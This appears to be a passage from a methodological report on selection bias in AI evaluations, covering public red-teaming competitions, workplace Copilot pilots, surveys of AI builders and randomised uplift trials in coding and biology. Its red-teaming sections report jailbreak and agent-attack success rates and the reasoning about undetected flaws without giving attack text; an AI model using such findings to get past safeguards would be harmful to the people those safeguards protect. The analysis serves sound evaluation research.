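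The ranking of the models still depended partly on who attacked them and how. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable in the competition, where attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against it. When the researchers reran a fixed set of 2,679 successful attacks on every model, two others failed more often than Gemini. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant in both tests.

Public exercises can also select people in stages. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was open to any adult living in the country. It enrolled 457 people, and the organisers then chose the team for an in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers.

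Kennedy and colleagues argue that a developer's own staff cannot cover the full range of harms, partly because they are too alike and favour the company's categories of harm. They think public exercises can draw on the diversity of a whole country. Open entry does make more kinds of people eligible, but the 457 entrants had all heard of an unusual event and wanted to join. Choosing the top scorers then favours people who are good at the first-round tasks, which involved television spoilers, meal plans and travel advice. Recruiting people with a particular kind of knowledge widens coverage more directly. Another exercise, run with Singapore's government, looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages, which English-speaking volunteers could hardly have done.

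### People with experience of the harm

People recognise some failures more easily when those failures affect them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, whom many South Koreans regard as less capable. The researchers advertised on two online community sites, and 117 people expressed interest. Twenty took part, and each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express the stereotype.

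They made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. Many drew on their own experiences or fears. A private tutor, for instance, used what colleagues had said about parents who want only tutors from prestigious universities. Someone without that experience might not have thought of the situation.

Participants' distress and negative emotions rose substantially between the start and end of the task. Afterward, they thought others valued their group less, though their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that concerned the researchers, including shame, a pounding heart and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Many also said that protecting others gave them a sense of agency, and 14 said that 45 minutes was too short. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the stereotypes from that of 45 minutes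 of demanding work.

These results probably understate how much the task would harm the wider group. The advertisement warned of offensive content, which may have deterred people who expected it to hurt them. The researchers also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Both steps were right, but they removed some of the people whom the stereotype may affect most. As with the crowdworkers' choice of topics, protecting participants limited what researchers could learn.

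Weidinger and colleagues compared members of demographic groups with people outside them, which the Korean study did not do. Participants judged whether a chatbot had produced hate speech or stereotypes about a group. Members of the group said that it had in 45% of cases. For people outside the group, the paper gives 39% in one place and 30% in another. But testers who attacked the chatbot on the subject of their own group were not significantly more successful than other testers. In that exercise, at least, group membership affected whether people saw a reply as harmful more than whether they could provoke one. An organiser who can recruit only a few people from an affected group might therefore learn more by asking them to judge replies than to attack the chatbot, although judges also have to read offensive replies.

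### What "nothing found" means

When a red team finds no serious flaw, either the system has none or everyone missed it. The chance that everyone missed a particular flaw depends on how many testers of each type took part and how likely each was to find it. If there are *n*₁ testers of one type, each with chance *p*₁ of finding the flaw, *n*₂ of another type with chance *p*₂, and so on, then:

chance of missing the flaw = (1 − *p*₁)^*n*₁ × (1 − *p*₂)^*n*₂ × …

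Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a rare medicine. A red team has 200 general testers, each with a 0.1% chance of finding this failure. The chance that they all miss it is 0.999^200, or about 82%. If five pharmacists join, each with a 20% chance of finding it, the chance that all five miss it is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance that the whole team misses it is then 0.82 × 0.33, or about 27%. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table.

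| Red team | Chance that everyone misses the flaw |
|---|---|
| 200 general testers | 82% |
| 1,315 general testers | 27% |
| 200 general testers and 5 pharmacists | 27% |
| 200 general testers and 5 pharmacists who all think alike | 65% |

Adding the five pharmacists helps find this flaw more than adding 1,100 general testers would, but they might not help at all with a flaw in how the chatbot writes code. If nobody on the team would ever try the kind of request that exposes a flaw, every *p* is zero and the chance of missing it is 100%, however many people take part. Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers were in this position with harmful code.

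The formula assumes that the testers are independent, so one person's failure doesn't change the next person's chance of success. Real testers often learn from the same websites or have the same training. In an extreme case, the five pharmacists all know the same things, so there is a 20% chance that they all find the flaw and an 80% chance that none does. The team's chance of missing it is then 0.82 × 0.8, or about 65%, as in the last row.

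Dependence between testers can also help. Organisers who assign testers different areas to search avoid duplicated work, and a tester may succeed by building on someone else's partial success.

The formula also counts people as if each type of tester tried equally hard, which is a problem when a few people make most of the attempts. Whether 50 or 300 people share the attempts doesn't matter for a flaw that any attempt could reveal by luck. But if finding the flaw takes knowledge that only certain people have, thousands more attempts by the same 50 may add very little.

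Nobody knows *p* for a flaw that has not been found, but a failed search limits how high it could plausibly be. When *n* independent testers find nothing, the 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is roughly 3/*n*. For the 183 active participants in Anthropic's bounty, that limit is about 1.6%. Their failure is therefore compatible with a universal jailbreak that about 16 in 1,000 similar attackers would find with similar effort.

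The public event gives a rough check on this, since one of its 339 counted participants found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 people in the bounty had had the same chance, there would still have been a 58% chance that none of them found one. The systems and conditions differed, so this doesn't show that the first system had a universal jailbreak, but the two results are less contradictory than they look.

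### Whether a flaw exists and how often people meet it

Self-selection is not a concern when red teaming aims to show that a flaw exists, because that takes skilled participants, not representative ones. If one person makes a system fail and others can reproduce it, the finding stands regardless of who that person is or how many others tried. In the agent competition, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attacks that worked on several models with only small changes. Four of these families each came from a single participant. A more representative group of 464 people would probably have found fewer.

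The objection is only partly right about claims that a flaw does not exist. Those claims require people who between them would try every relevant kind of attack, though not a sample that mirrors the population. Skilled volunteers with similar backgrounds may leave many kinds of attack untried.

It fails for claims about frequency. How often users meet a failure depends on how often they get into the situation that causes it as well as on how the system behaves once they are there:

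frequency of a failure = share of conversations in that situation × failure rate in that situation

Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose in half of the conversations about a certain medicine, and one conversation in 10,000 is about that medicine. Users will get a wrong dose in one conversation in 20,000. Red teamers who concentrate on the medicine might report a failure rate of 50% or more, because they also look for the wording most likely to cause an error. Their data contain no information about the first term in the formula, the share of users' conversations that are about the medicine.

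In the agent competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. Both figures are easy to mistake for how often the model fails. The success rate per attempt depends on how many attempts came from experts and how many from beginners. The share of scenarios with at least one success shows whether flaws exist, and it can only rise as people keep trying.

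Dziemian and colleagues warn that their success rates and rankings of attack methods do not translate directly into risk in normal use. They describe the rates as an upper limit, because participants had more information than real attackers usually would. That limit is doubtful for a skilled attacker, who could do better than an average that includes beginners' failed attempts.

A better estimate of how often failures occur requires people who use the system as they ordinarily would. NIST's pilot recruited field testers as well as red teamers. The field testers used the same types of application to plan meals and trips or to learn about television series. According to NIST, field testing can reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" an AI system helps or harms people.

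NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. Red teaming produced a higher overall score than field testing for the trip planner (2.88 against 2.36) and the meal planner (3.39 against 2.80), but a lower one for the television application (3.55 against 4.29).

The exception may not mean that ordinary users ran into more failures, because the overall scores combine experts' judgements of the conversations with the testers' answers to a questionnaire, and the two groups answered different questions. On the experts' judgements alone, the television application had a slightly higher risk score in red teaming than with ordinary users. Red teaming also scored higher for all three applications on whether the application had broken its rules. This is expected, since red teamers were trying to make the applications break their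 rules, and it is a reason not to use their rate as an estimate for everyone else.

Ordinary use also raises the question of what counts as a failure. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They argue that judgements about safety should start from people's everyday experience of harm, and note that public exercises usually let people test only systems a company has already built. A volunteer can show that a chatbot breaks its developer's rules, but has little say in what those rules are.

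## Workplace pilots and staff surveys that rely on volunteers

An employer testing an AI tool usually wants to know how it will suit staff in general, but the people who ask to try it first are seldom typical. In late 2024 the UK's Department for Business and Trade tried to avoid this problem by giving some of its licences to people who had not volunteered.

### A pilot with a random sample inside it

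The department had 1,000 licences for a three-month pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The first 70% or so went to volunteers, and the department assigned the rest to a random sample of staff, balanced by grade and part of the organisation. This made the users more typical of the staff, but it did not create a control condition, because the department did not randomly choose anyone to go without Copilot.

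In November the department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, whether or not they had used Copilot. They listed each task they had used it for and rated the tool overall. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) gives a response rate of 32%, based on the 300 people who returned a diary and agreed to have it analysed. Volunteers wrote 82% of these diaries.

| | Volunteers | Random sample |
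|---|---|---|
| Licences | about 700 | about 300 |
| Diaries analysed | about 246 | about 54 |
| Share who returned a diary | about 35% | about 18% |

The figures in the table are approximate because they are derived from the department's rounded percentages. Volunteers were about twice as likely as the random group to return a diary. But about two thirds of the volunteers sent nothing usable, even though they had agreed to take part in the evaluation as a condition of their licence.

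Of the people who returned diaries, 72% were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Another 19% skipped the question, so 88% of those who answered were satisfied.

Volunteers were over-represented, so the department compared their satisfaction with that of the random group. It found no significant difference and did not weight the results. It concluded that the respondents could be considered representative of the department, but warned that they might differ in ways it had not identified.

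The department was right that an uneven response need not cause bias. But calculating the bias in an average requires the difference between respondents and non-respondents, and the department compared two groups of respondents. If the people who returned diaries in both groups were mostly those who liked Copilot, the comparison would show two satisfied groups, however disappointed the non-respondents were.

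The test was also too small to detect a moderate difference. Even if all 54 people in the random group had rated Copilot, the difference between the two groups' satisfaction rates would have had a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so a true gap of 10 points would probably have gone unnoticed. The department's test used the full rating scale, which may have made it somewhat more sensitive than a comparison of satisfaction rates.

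If 50% of the non-respondents would have been satisfied, the bias is:

(1 − 0.32) × (72 − 50) ≈ 15 percentage points

Satisfaction among all licence holders would then be about 57%. The 50% is invented, and more extreme assumptions would move the result much further.

Microsoft's usage records covered all licence holders, including those who returned no diary. In the main diary week, 67% of them used Copilot at least once, so about a third did not use it. Only 3% of the people who returned diaries said they had not used it during the pilot. The two figures cover different periods, so someone who was inactive that week may have used Copilot in another. The department could not directly compare how much respondents and non-respondents used Copilot because it could not get records for individuals.

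Selection also affected which tasks appear in the diaries, because people recorded those for which they had chosen to use Copilot. The average saving of 1.3 hours on drafting a document therefore doesn't apply to every document. The department made one useful correction by counting time as lost if someone had not used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

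Follow-up research could not make up for the missing diaries, because the department chose its 13 interviewees from people who had returned one and found colleagues without Copilot by asking the same people for names. It did make sure to include two licence holders who had never used the tool. The department could have made better use of the design by pursuing the random group by phone, as the researchers did with the opt-out angina patients. If most of those 300 people had replied, their answers alone would have been a better guide to the wider staff than the diaries from all 1,000 licence holders.

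A larger pilot does not solve the problem either. The department's pilot was part of a trial covering 20,000 government employees in 12 organisations. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 7,115 users, about 36% of the licence holders, answered a survey and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The response rate was close to the one for the diaries. The trial had no comparison group.

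### Adding a comparison group

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions surveyed staff without Copilot as well as those with it. It had given out 3,549 licences, first come, first served, to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. They all worked in central offices, so the trial provides no evidence about jobcentre staff. For the comparison group, the department invited a random sample of 9,300 employees without a licence, matched to users by grade and business area. The response rate was 48% among users and 27% in the comparison group.

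The two groups of respondents were fairly similar in grade, age and type of job, but users had been much more interested in Copilot from the start and had more experience with AI. In *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the department adjusted its estimates for these differences in steps, and the table gives the estimated effect of having Copilot at three of those steps. The background characteristics are grade, part of the organisation, gender, age, type of job and health.

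| Outcome | No adjustment | Adjusted for background | Also adjusted for interest in AI and experience with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved per day | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Job satisfaction (7-point scale) | +0.70 | +0.67 | +0.56 |
| Satisfaction with quality of own work (7-point scale) | +0.48 | +0.47 | +0.49 |

Adjusting for interest in AI and experience with it nearly doubled the estimated time saving, reduced the estimated effect on job satisfaction and hardly changed the estimated effect on quality. If the adjustments are right, the volunteers' enthusiasm had led the trial to underestimate the time saving and overestimate the effect on job satisfaction.

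The department suggests that keen users may spend longer on tasks such as searching for information or refining emails, with or without Copilot. If so, a simple comparison with colleagues who spend less time on these tasks anyway would understate the time Copilot saves. This is plausible, but the department had no measurements from before the trial to check it against.

The lack of a baseline also makes the adjustment less reliable. Users reported their initial interest in Copilot only after using it for weeks or months. Those who found it useful may remember more early interest than they had, and those who were disappointed may remember less. Adjusting for remembered interest would then partly adjust for how well the trial had gone. The adjustment also cannot remove differences that the survey did not measure, such as motivation. People who were already happier at work may have been more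 likely to sign up, just as the employees who joined the wellness scheme in Illinois already had healthier habits.

The 19-minute figure is also hard to interpret. It averages the estimated savings on eight kinds of task, which ranged from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching for information. These savings add up to 155 minutes a day, but only 30% of users said in the same survey that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. The estimates for individual tasks therefore probably don't correspond closely to actual minutes, and adjusting for enthusiasm can't correct this.

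### Asking people before and after

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) surveyed participants before they used Copilot in a trial across more than 50 government agencies in the first half of 2024. According to *Appendix B*, the DTA's description of its methods, participants nominated themselves or were picked by their agencies. Before the trial, 73% of respondents were optimistic about Copilot and 66% were already familiar with generative AI. The DTA acknowledges that participants were probably more positive than the rest of the public service.

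At the end of the Copilot trial, 77% of survey respondents were optimistic. But the first survey had 1,556 responses and the last had 831, so optimism could have risen because less optimistic people stopped answering. To avoid comparing different people, the evaluators measured changes in opinion among participants who had answered both surveys, though only 330 had done so. The trial also had no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how much of any change was due to Copilot.

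The agency also compared its respondents with the whole workforce. Service delivery staff, who deal with the public, were 25.5% of the workforce but 4% of respondents to the final survey. Computing staff were 5% of the workforce and 22% of respondents. An evaluator can correct for a known imbalance like this by weighting the responses, as long as the few service delivery staff who answered resemble those who did not.

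The Digital Transformation Agency adds that its sample was large enough to keep the margin of error within 5 percentage points. This margin measures only the chance variation expected in a random sample, not selection bias. A survey of 831 enthusiasts has much the same margin of error as one of 831 randomly chosen employees.

Initial enthusiasm does not always lead to favourable results. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers the department's part of the same trial. The 218 participants began with high expectations, but most ended up using Copilot two or three times a week or less, and some stopped using it because its performance disappointed them. Colleagues with lower expectations might have been more patient with it.

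### Surveys of people who build AI

Surveys of technical workers face the same problems, and some of their results inform judgements about how much AI is speeding up its own development. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason for the difference may be that people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. For instance, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time without helping the project much.

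METR found participants through the coding site GitHub, university and conference directories, social media, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, although about 70% of participants received payment, averaging $200. With a response rate that low, almost all the weight in a population average belongs to people who did not answer. Suppose that respondents report an average gain of 2 times and non-respondents would have reported 1.3 times. The average for everyone emailed is then:

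0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 1.3 ≈ 1.3

These averages are invented, and METR reported medians, but medians have the same problem. METR warns that people who finish such a survey may have thought a lot about the subject or have unusual views on AI.

### Selection and misjudgement

A survey can also be wrong because respondents misjudge their own productivity. The total error is the sum of two parts:

error = (respondents' reported gain − their true gain) + (respondents' true gain − everyone's true gain)

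A voluntary survey of productivity gains can be wrong because respondents misjudge their own gains and because their gains differ from those of the whole workforce. Suppose respondents report a 50% gain, their true gain is 20%, and the true gain across the workforce is 10%. The survey overstates the workforce's gain by 40 percentage points, 30 from misjudgement and 10 from selection. Persuading everyone to answer would remove only the selection error, and timing the respondents' work would remove only the misjudgement.

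In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working speed by an average of 40 percentage points. Selection cannot explain this gap, because the estimates and the measurements came from the same developers.

The Department for Business and Trade also ran a much smaller check, watching 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. On data analysis, people with Copilot took about 25 minutes and those without took about 21, and the work done with Copilot was less accurate, although people had reported in the diaries that Copilot saved time on data analysis. Summarising reports took about 13 minutes with Copilot and 42 without. With only two or three people in each group, any of these differences could reflect individual skill.

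The department took the broad similarity between the diaries and the set tasks as a sign that bias had little effect on its estimates of time saved. But the people it watched had either returned a diary or been named by someone who had. Watching them could therefore show whether they misjudged their savings, but not whether they differed from people who never replied.

The two errors are harder to separate in METR's survey. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined, and METR offers four possible explanations. Its staff may estimate more accurately because they know about the earlier findings on overestimation, or those findings may have made them too cautious. They may have different tasks from other respondents, or less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. The first two explanations concern how staff estimate their gains, while the last two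 would mean that they really do gain less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

Selection in the other groups could also explain part of the difference. METR's staff were far more likely to respond than the strangers it emailed, so the staff group probably includes more people with nothing remarkable to report.

METR also looked closely at seven respondents who gave estimates of 10 times or more on at least two questions about value. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

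### Staff polls at AI companies

AI companies run similar surveys of their own employees and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. According to METR, the surveys in the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for its Mythos model was a Slack poll of 130 people. The larger poll may still over-represent enthusiastic users.

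Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, whom it recruited through internal channels and direct approaches. Respondents reported an average productivity gain of 50% and estimated that 27% of their work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would not otherwise have been done, so some of the extra output may have been low priority.

Anthropic compared the 50% with a company record. When its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, its coding tool, the number of code changes accepted per engineer per day rose by 67%. That count does not depend on who answers a survey or how well they judge their own work. But it does not measure the value of the changes, and other things may have changed at the same time.

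The Mythos poll matters for safety because Anthropic uses evidence about productivity to assess whether AI is dangerously accelerating AI development. The system card for Mythos Preview reported a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic has disclosed almost nothing about how it conducted the poll, including the question it asked. The essay estimates that if AI were as useful as having all employees work four times as fast, overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, which is close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration.

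The essay's low-confidence guess is that the real gain is equivalent to employees working about 1.55 times as fast. By the same method, AI progress would then be only about 1.2 times as fast. Whether the company is near its own threshold therefore depends heavily on what the respondents meant by a fourfold gain and whether they were right.

For this purpose, the author would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the question than from an unbiased sample of staff. METR similarly recommends asking managers or people who study productivity. This makes sense for estimating how much faster the company is working, because respondents then act as expert judges and do not need to be typical. A random sample is still better for finding out how much a typical employee gains.

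Experts chosen for a survey can still misjudge, and those inside an AI company may have a stake in the answer. Redwood Research suggests that an outside organisation conduct the surveys or interviews, preferably in the same way at every AI company.

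## Randomised trials when people refuse to work without AI

A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps workers, instead of relying on their guesses, but only if they do some of the work without AI. By late 2025 many software developers were reluctant to work without it. METR has run two trials of AI coding tools, and in the second this reluctance affected which developers joined, which tasks they submitted and which tasks they finished.

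### The first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The researchers asked them to list real tasks from their own open-source projects, such as fixing bugs, and to break up any that would take more than two hours. The developers forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task, and they recorded how long it took. Every developer worked under both conditions, and the researchers compared the tasks where AI was allowed with those where it was not.

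The result is a percentage change in time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

In the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and even afterwards they estimated a 20% reduction.

The sample was small and unusual. METR kept about 20 of the 51 developers who filled in a survey of interest, choosing those who had contributed heavily to their projects. Several of them left early for reasons unrelated to the study, and the rest had worked on their projects for an average of five years. AI seemed to slow them down more on tasks they knew well, so the researchers warn against applying the result to people working on new or unfamiliar code. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates that results from repeat trials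 could plausibly range from −55% to +193% if they varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics.

Reluctance to work without AI had little visible effect on this trial. Developers failed to finish seven tasks where AI was banned and six where it was allowed. Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, allowing AI slowed work by 21%, close to the main result. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because the task proved too hard, and told the researchers that the ban on AI was not the reason.

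### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the two groups separately.

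| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out AI having made no difference. The blogger TFD (2026) combined the two groups in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a change of −6%.

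Some people online reported the second trial as showing an 18% productivity boost. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects that METR had called the data too compromised to give a reliable result. The −18% estimate also comes from only ten people and is a change in time per task, not in output. Someone who needs 18% less time per task can do 1 / 0.82 = 1.22 times as many tasks in an hour, a gain of 22%.

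The +19% and −18% figures are not a simple before-and-after comparison either, because the first covers all 16 original developers and the second covers only the ten who came back. The AI tools and the pay also changed in between.

### Developers and tasks missing from the data

METR found it harder to recruit and keep developers for the second trial, because more of them did not want to do half their work without AI. One original participant felt "torn" between wanting to help METR update its data and enjoying work with AI.

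The economists James Heckman and Jeffrey Smith discussed this problem in 1995 under the name randomisation bias. It is narrower than self-selection in general, because it arises only when the prospect of random assignment changes who enrols. A developer who would let researchers record her ordinary work may decline once she learns that she will have to do a randomly chosen half of her tasks without AI.

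Developers who joined could still keep tasks out of the trial, and 30% to 50% told METR they were doing so. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

That figure is a share of developers, not tasks, and a developer who held back one task counts the same as one who held back most of them. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their work, only 10% of the work would be missing.

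The effect of withholding depends on how much work is missing and how much time AI would have saved on it. Suppose the submitted tasks make up 80% of the work, measured in hours without AI, and take 4% less time with AI. The withheld tasks make up the other 20% and would take 50% less time. The true change is then:

0.8 × (−4%) + 0.2 × (−50%) ≈ −13%

The trial would have measured less than a third of the real saving. The table repeats the calculation for other invented values, keeping the change on the submitted tasks at −4%.

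| Share of work withheld | Withheld tasks would change by −25% | By −50% | By −90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6% | −9% | −13% |
| 20% | −8% | −13% | −21% |
| 40% | −12% | −22% | −38% |

The top row might be closer to the truth than the bottom row, which applies if METR's survey means that about 40% of the work was missing. METR believes that selection affected a minority of developers and a minority of tasks.

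Some developers submitted tasks and then abandoned them when the coin flip ruled out AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Like participants dropping out, this can make the two groups of tasks unequal after random assignment. For example, if half of all tasks take two hours with or without AI, and the other half take ten hours without AI and five with it, the average is 6 hours without AI and 3.5 with it, a 42% reduction. But if developers abandon half of the long tasks when they cannot use AI, the average without AI falls to about 4.7 hours, and the reduction appears to be only 25%.

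Adjusting for developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take, as METR does, would correct much of this error, because it compares long tasks with other long tasks. It cannot correct for developers abandoning tasks that turn out harder than they forecast. Researchers can also calculate bounds on how far unequal dropout could have moved a result. METR judged abandoned tasks to be a less serious problem than the loss of developers and tasks that never entered the trial.

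Lower pay probably made all of this worse. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second, so developers got less compensation for the extra time a task takes without AI. If a task takes 20 hours by hand instead of two, the extra 18 hours would earn $2,700 at the old rate and $900 at the new one. METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason selection increased, but it cut pay over the same period in which the tools improved, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

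### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

METR thinks its trial probably underestimates how much time AI saved developers. This follows if people kept out the work they expected AI to help with most, and if AI would in fact have helped more with that work.

The developers' accounts and the rules of the trial both support the first of these. Developers could ignore AI even when they were allowed to use it, so a sceptic lost nothing by joining, while an enthusiast had to give up AI on half the tasks.

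The evidence for the second is weaker. In the first trial, developers were badly wrong about the average effect of AI but had some idea of where it would help more. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast a saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. TFD found a similar pattern in the second trial, with a change of −12% on tasks that developers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and −5% on the others. That difference may be exaggerated, because TFD tried several cutoffs and leaned towards one that produced a large gap. A cutoff in hours also selects long tasks, which do not always have the largest percentage saving.

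TFD then made a rough allowance for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they would have gained about as much as the highest estimates in the data. This gave a change of −20%. TFD chose the assumptions to favour a large speedup and does not present the figure as a best guess. The true speedup could still be larger, since withheld tasks like the one that takes two hours instead of 20 may benefit more than any of the submitted tasks.

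People may also refuse to work without AI for reasons other than speed. After the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor that METR had given most of them, although AI had slowed the group down. Some found that working with AI took less effort. If developers stayed out of the second trial because they find coding by hand tedious, we can infer little from their absence about how much time AI would have saved them.

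Other influences could have inflated the measured speedup. Developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it, a possibility Becker and colleagues raised in their first paper. One participant in the second trial compared coding without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A trial with such developers would correctly measure how much they would slow down if they lost access to AI tomorrow, but it would overstate how much faster they are than before they started using it.

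The pay cut may also have driven away the most experienced developers, who can often earn more elsewhere. The first trial suggested that AI helps least with code that people know well, so if $50 an hour attracted less experienced developers, the later trial would have overstated the benefit for the kind of people who took part in early 2025. There is no direct evidence of this, but a lower rate would not necessarily bias the result in the same direction as reluctance to give up AI.

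Several developers said the quality of their work differed with and without AI. The time saved overstates the benefit if they accepted worse code to finish sooner, and understates it if they used AI to add tests and documentation. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running also had trouble saying how long each task took, which could make the estimated time savings too high or too low.

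METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. These can differ widely when AI changes what people choose to do. Developers in the second trial reported attempting different tasks because of AI, so even a correct estimate of time saved could overstate the gain in value.

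METR is probably right about the direction of the selection effect on time, but the size of the effect is unknown. A lower bound in this sense accounts only for selection, not for chance, and the confidence intervals still include a slowdown of up to 9%. METR wrote in February 2026 that the data were "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is less cautious and says the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". That may well be true, but the evidence for it comes more from what developers told METR than from the measured times.

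### Designs that ask less of participants

METR has proposed several ways to reduce these problems, and each has a cost.

| Design | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people may accept working without AI | Costs more per hour and leaves out long projects |
| The same set task for everyone | Participants cannot withhold tasks | Less like ordinary work |
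| Each person works entirely with AI or entirely without it | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people may decline, and the estimate is less precise |
| Records of ordinary AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | People still choose when to use it |

Assigning each developer to one condition is less precise than having each work under both, which largely cancels out the big differences between developers. Assigning them to one condition also makes randomisation bias worse, since a participant could lose AI for the whole trial instead of half of it.

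METR also plans to use questionnaires and to test AI agents working alone, though the agent tests do not measure how people work. Records of ordinary use are plentiful and cover many kinds of work, but METR notes that they usually have selection effects and are hard to interpret.

Studies that use set tasks can be fairly cheap. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests timing people with the latest AI on about 50 tasks that average an hour each, at a cost of around $10,000 for every new model. Testing experts in valuable fields might cost ten times as much. Researchers would estimate how long each task takes without AI, so no participant would have to work without it, but any error in those estimates would carry over into the result.

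METR has since tried another way to avoid the problem, giving every participant AI to use on a set task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training an AI model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

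Participants could not withhold tasks, and being assigned an older model deters people less than having no AI. But the pilot's figure of 1.8 is the gain from one model to the next. To calculate the gain over working without AI, researchers would have to multiply 1.8 by the speedup from Opus 4.6 on the same task, and measuring that speedup would require people who are willing to work without AI. The result also covers a single task, which METR chose, and developers' ordinary work may contain few tasks like it.

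### Novices in a biology laboratory

Trials of whether AI could help people misuse biology also need a group without AI. The research group Active Site ran the largest such trial in Boston in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 beginners spent eight weeks on a series of laboratory tasks without human guidance. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

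*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 81% of participants were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, but half were from biological fields and about a third were from other sciences, technology or mathematics. The participants were therefore novices at the practical work, but they did not represent people without scientific training.

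Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance could produce, and with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

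There is little sign that people quit because they had no AI. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, 13 with AI and 12 without. Different kinds of people may have left each group, but the similar numbers contrast with METR's second trial, where some developers abandoned tasks because they could not use AI. Students earning a wage for learning something new may also mind working without AI less than professionals who have built it into their daily work. However, the Active Site researchers excluded anyone who refused random assignment, so randomisation bias could still have affected who entered the trial.

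The researchers counted everyone who dropped out as not having completed the tasks. This keeps the two randomly assigned groups intact and estimates the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered a system whether or not people use it. They also analysed only the 128 people who met the attendance rule. The choice mattered for one of the tasks:

| People analysed | Success with AI | Success without AI | P value |
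|---|---|---|---|
| All 153 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The 128 who attended | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

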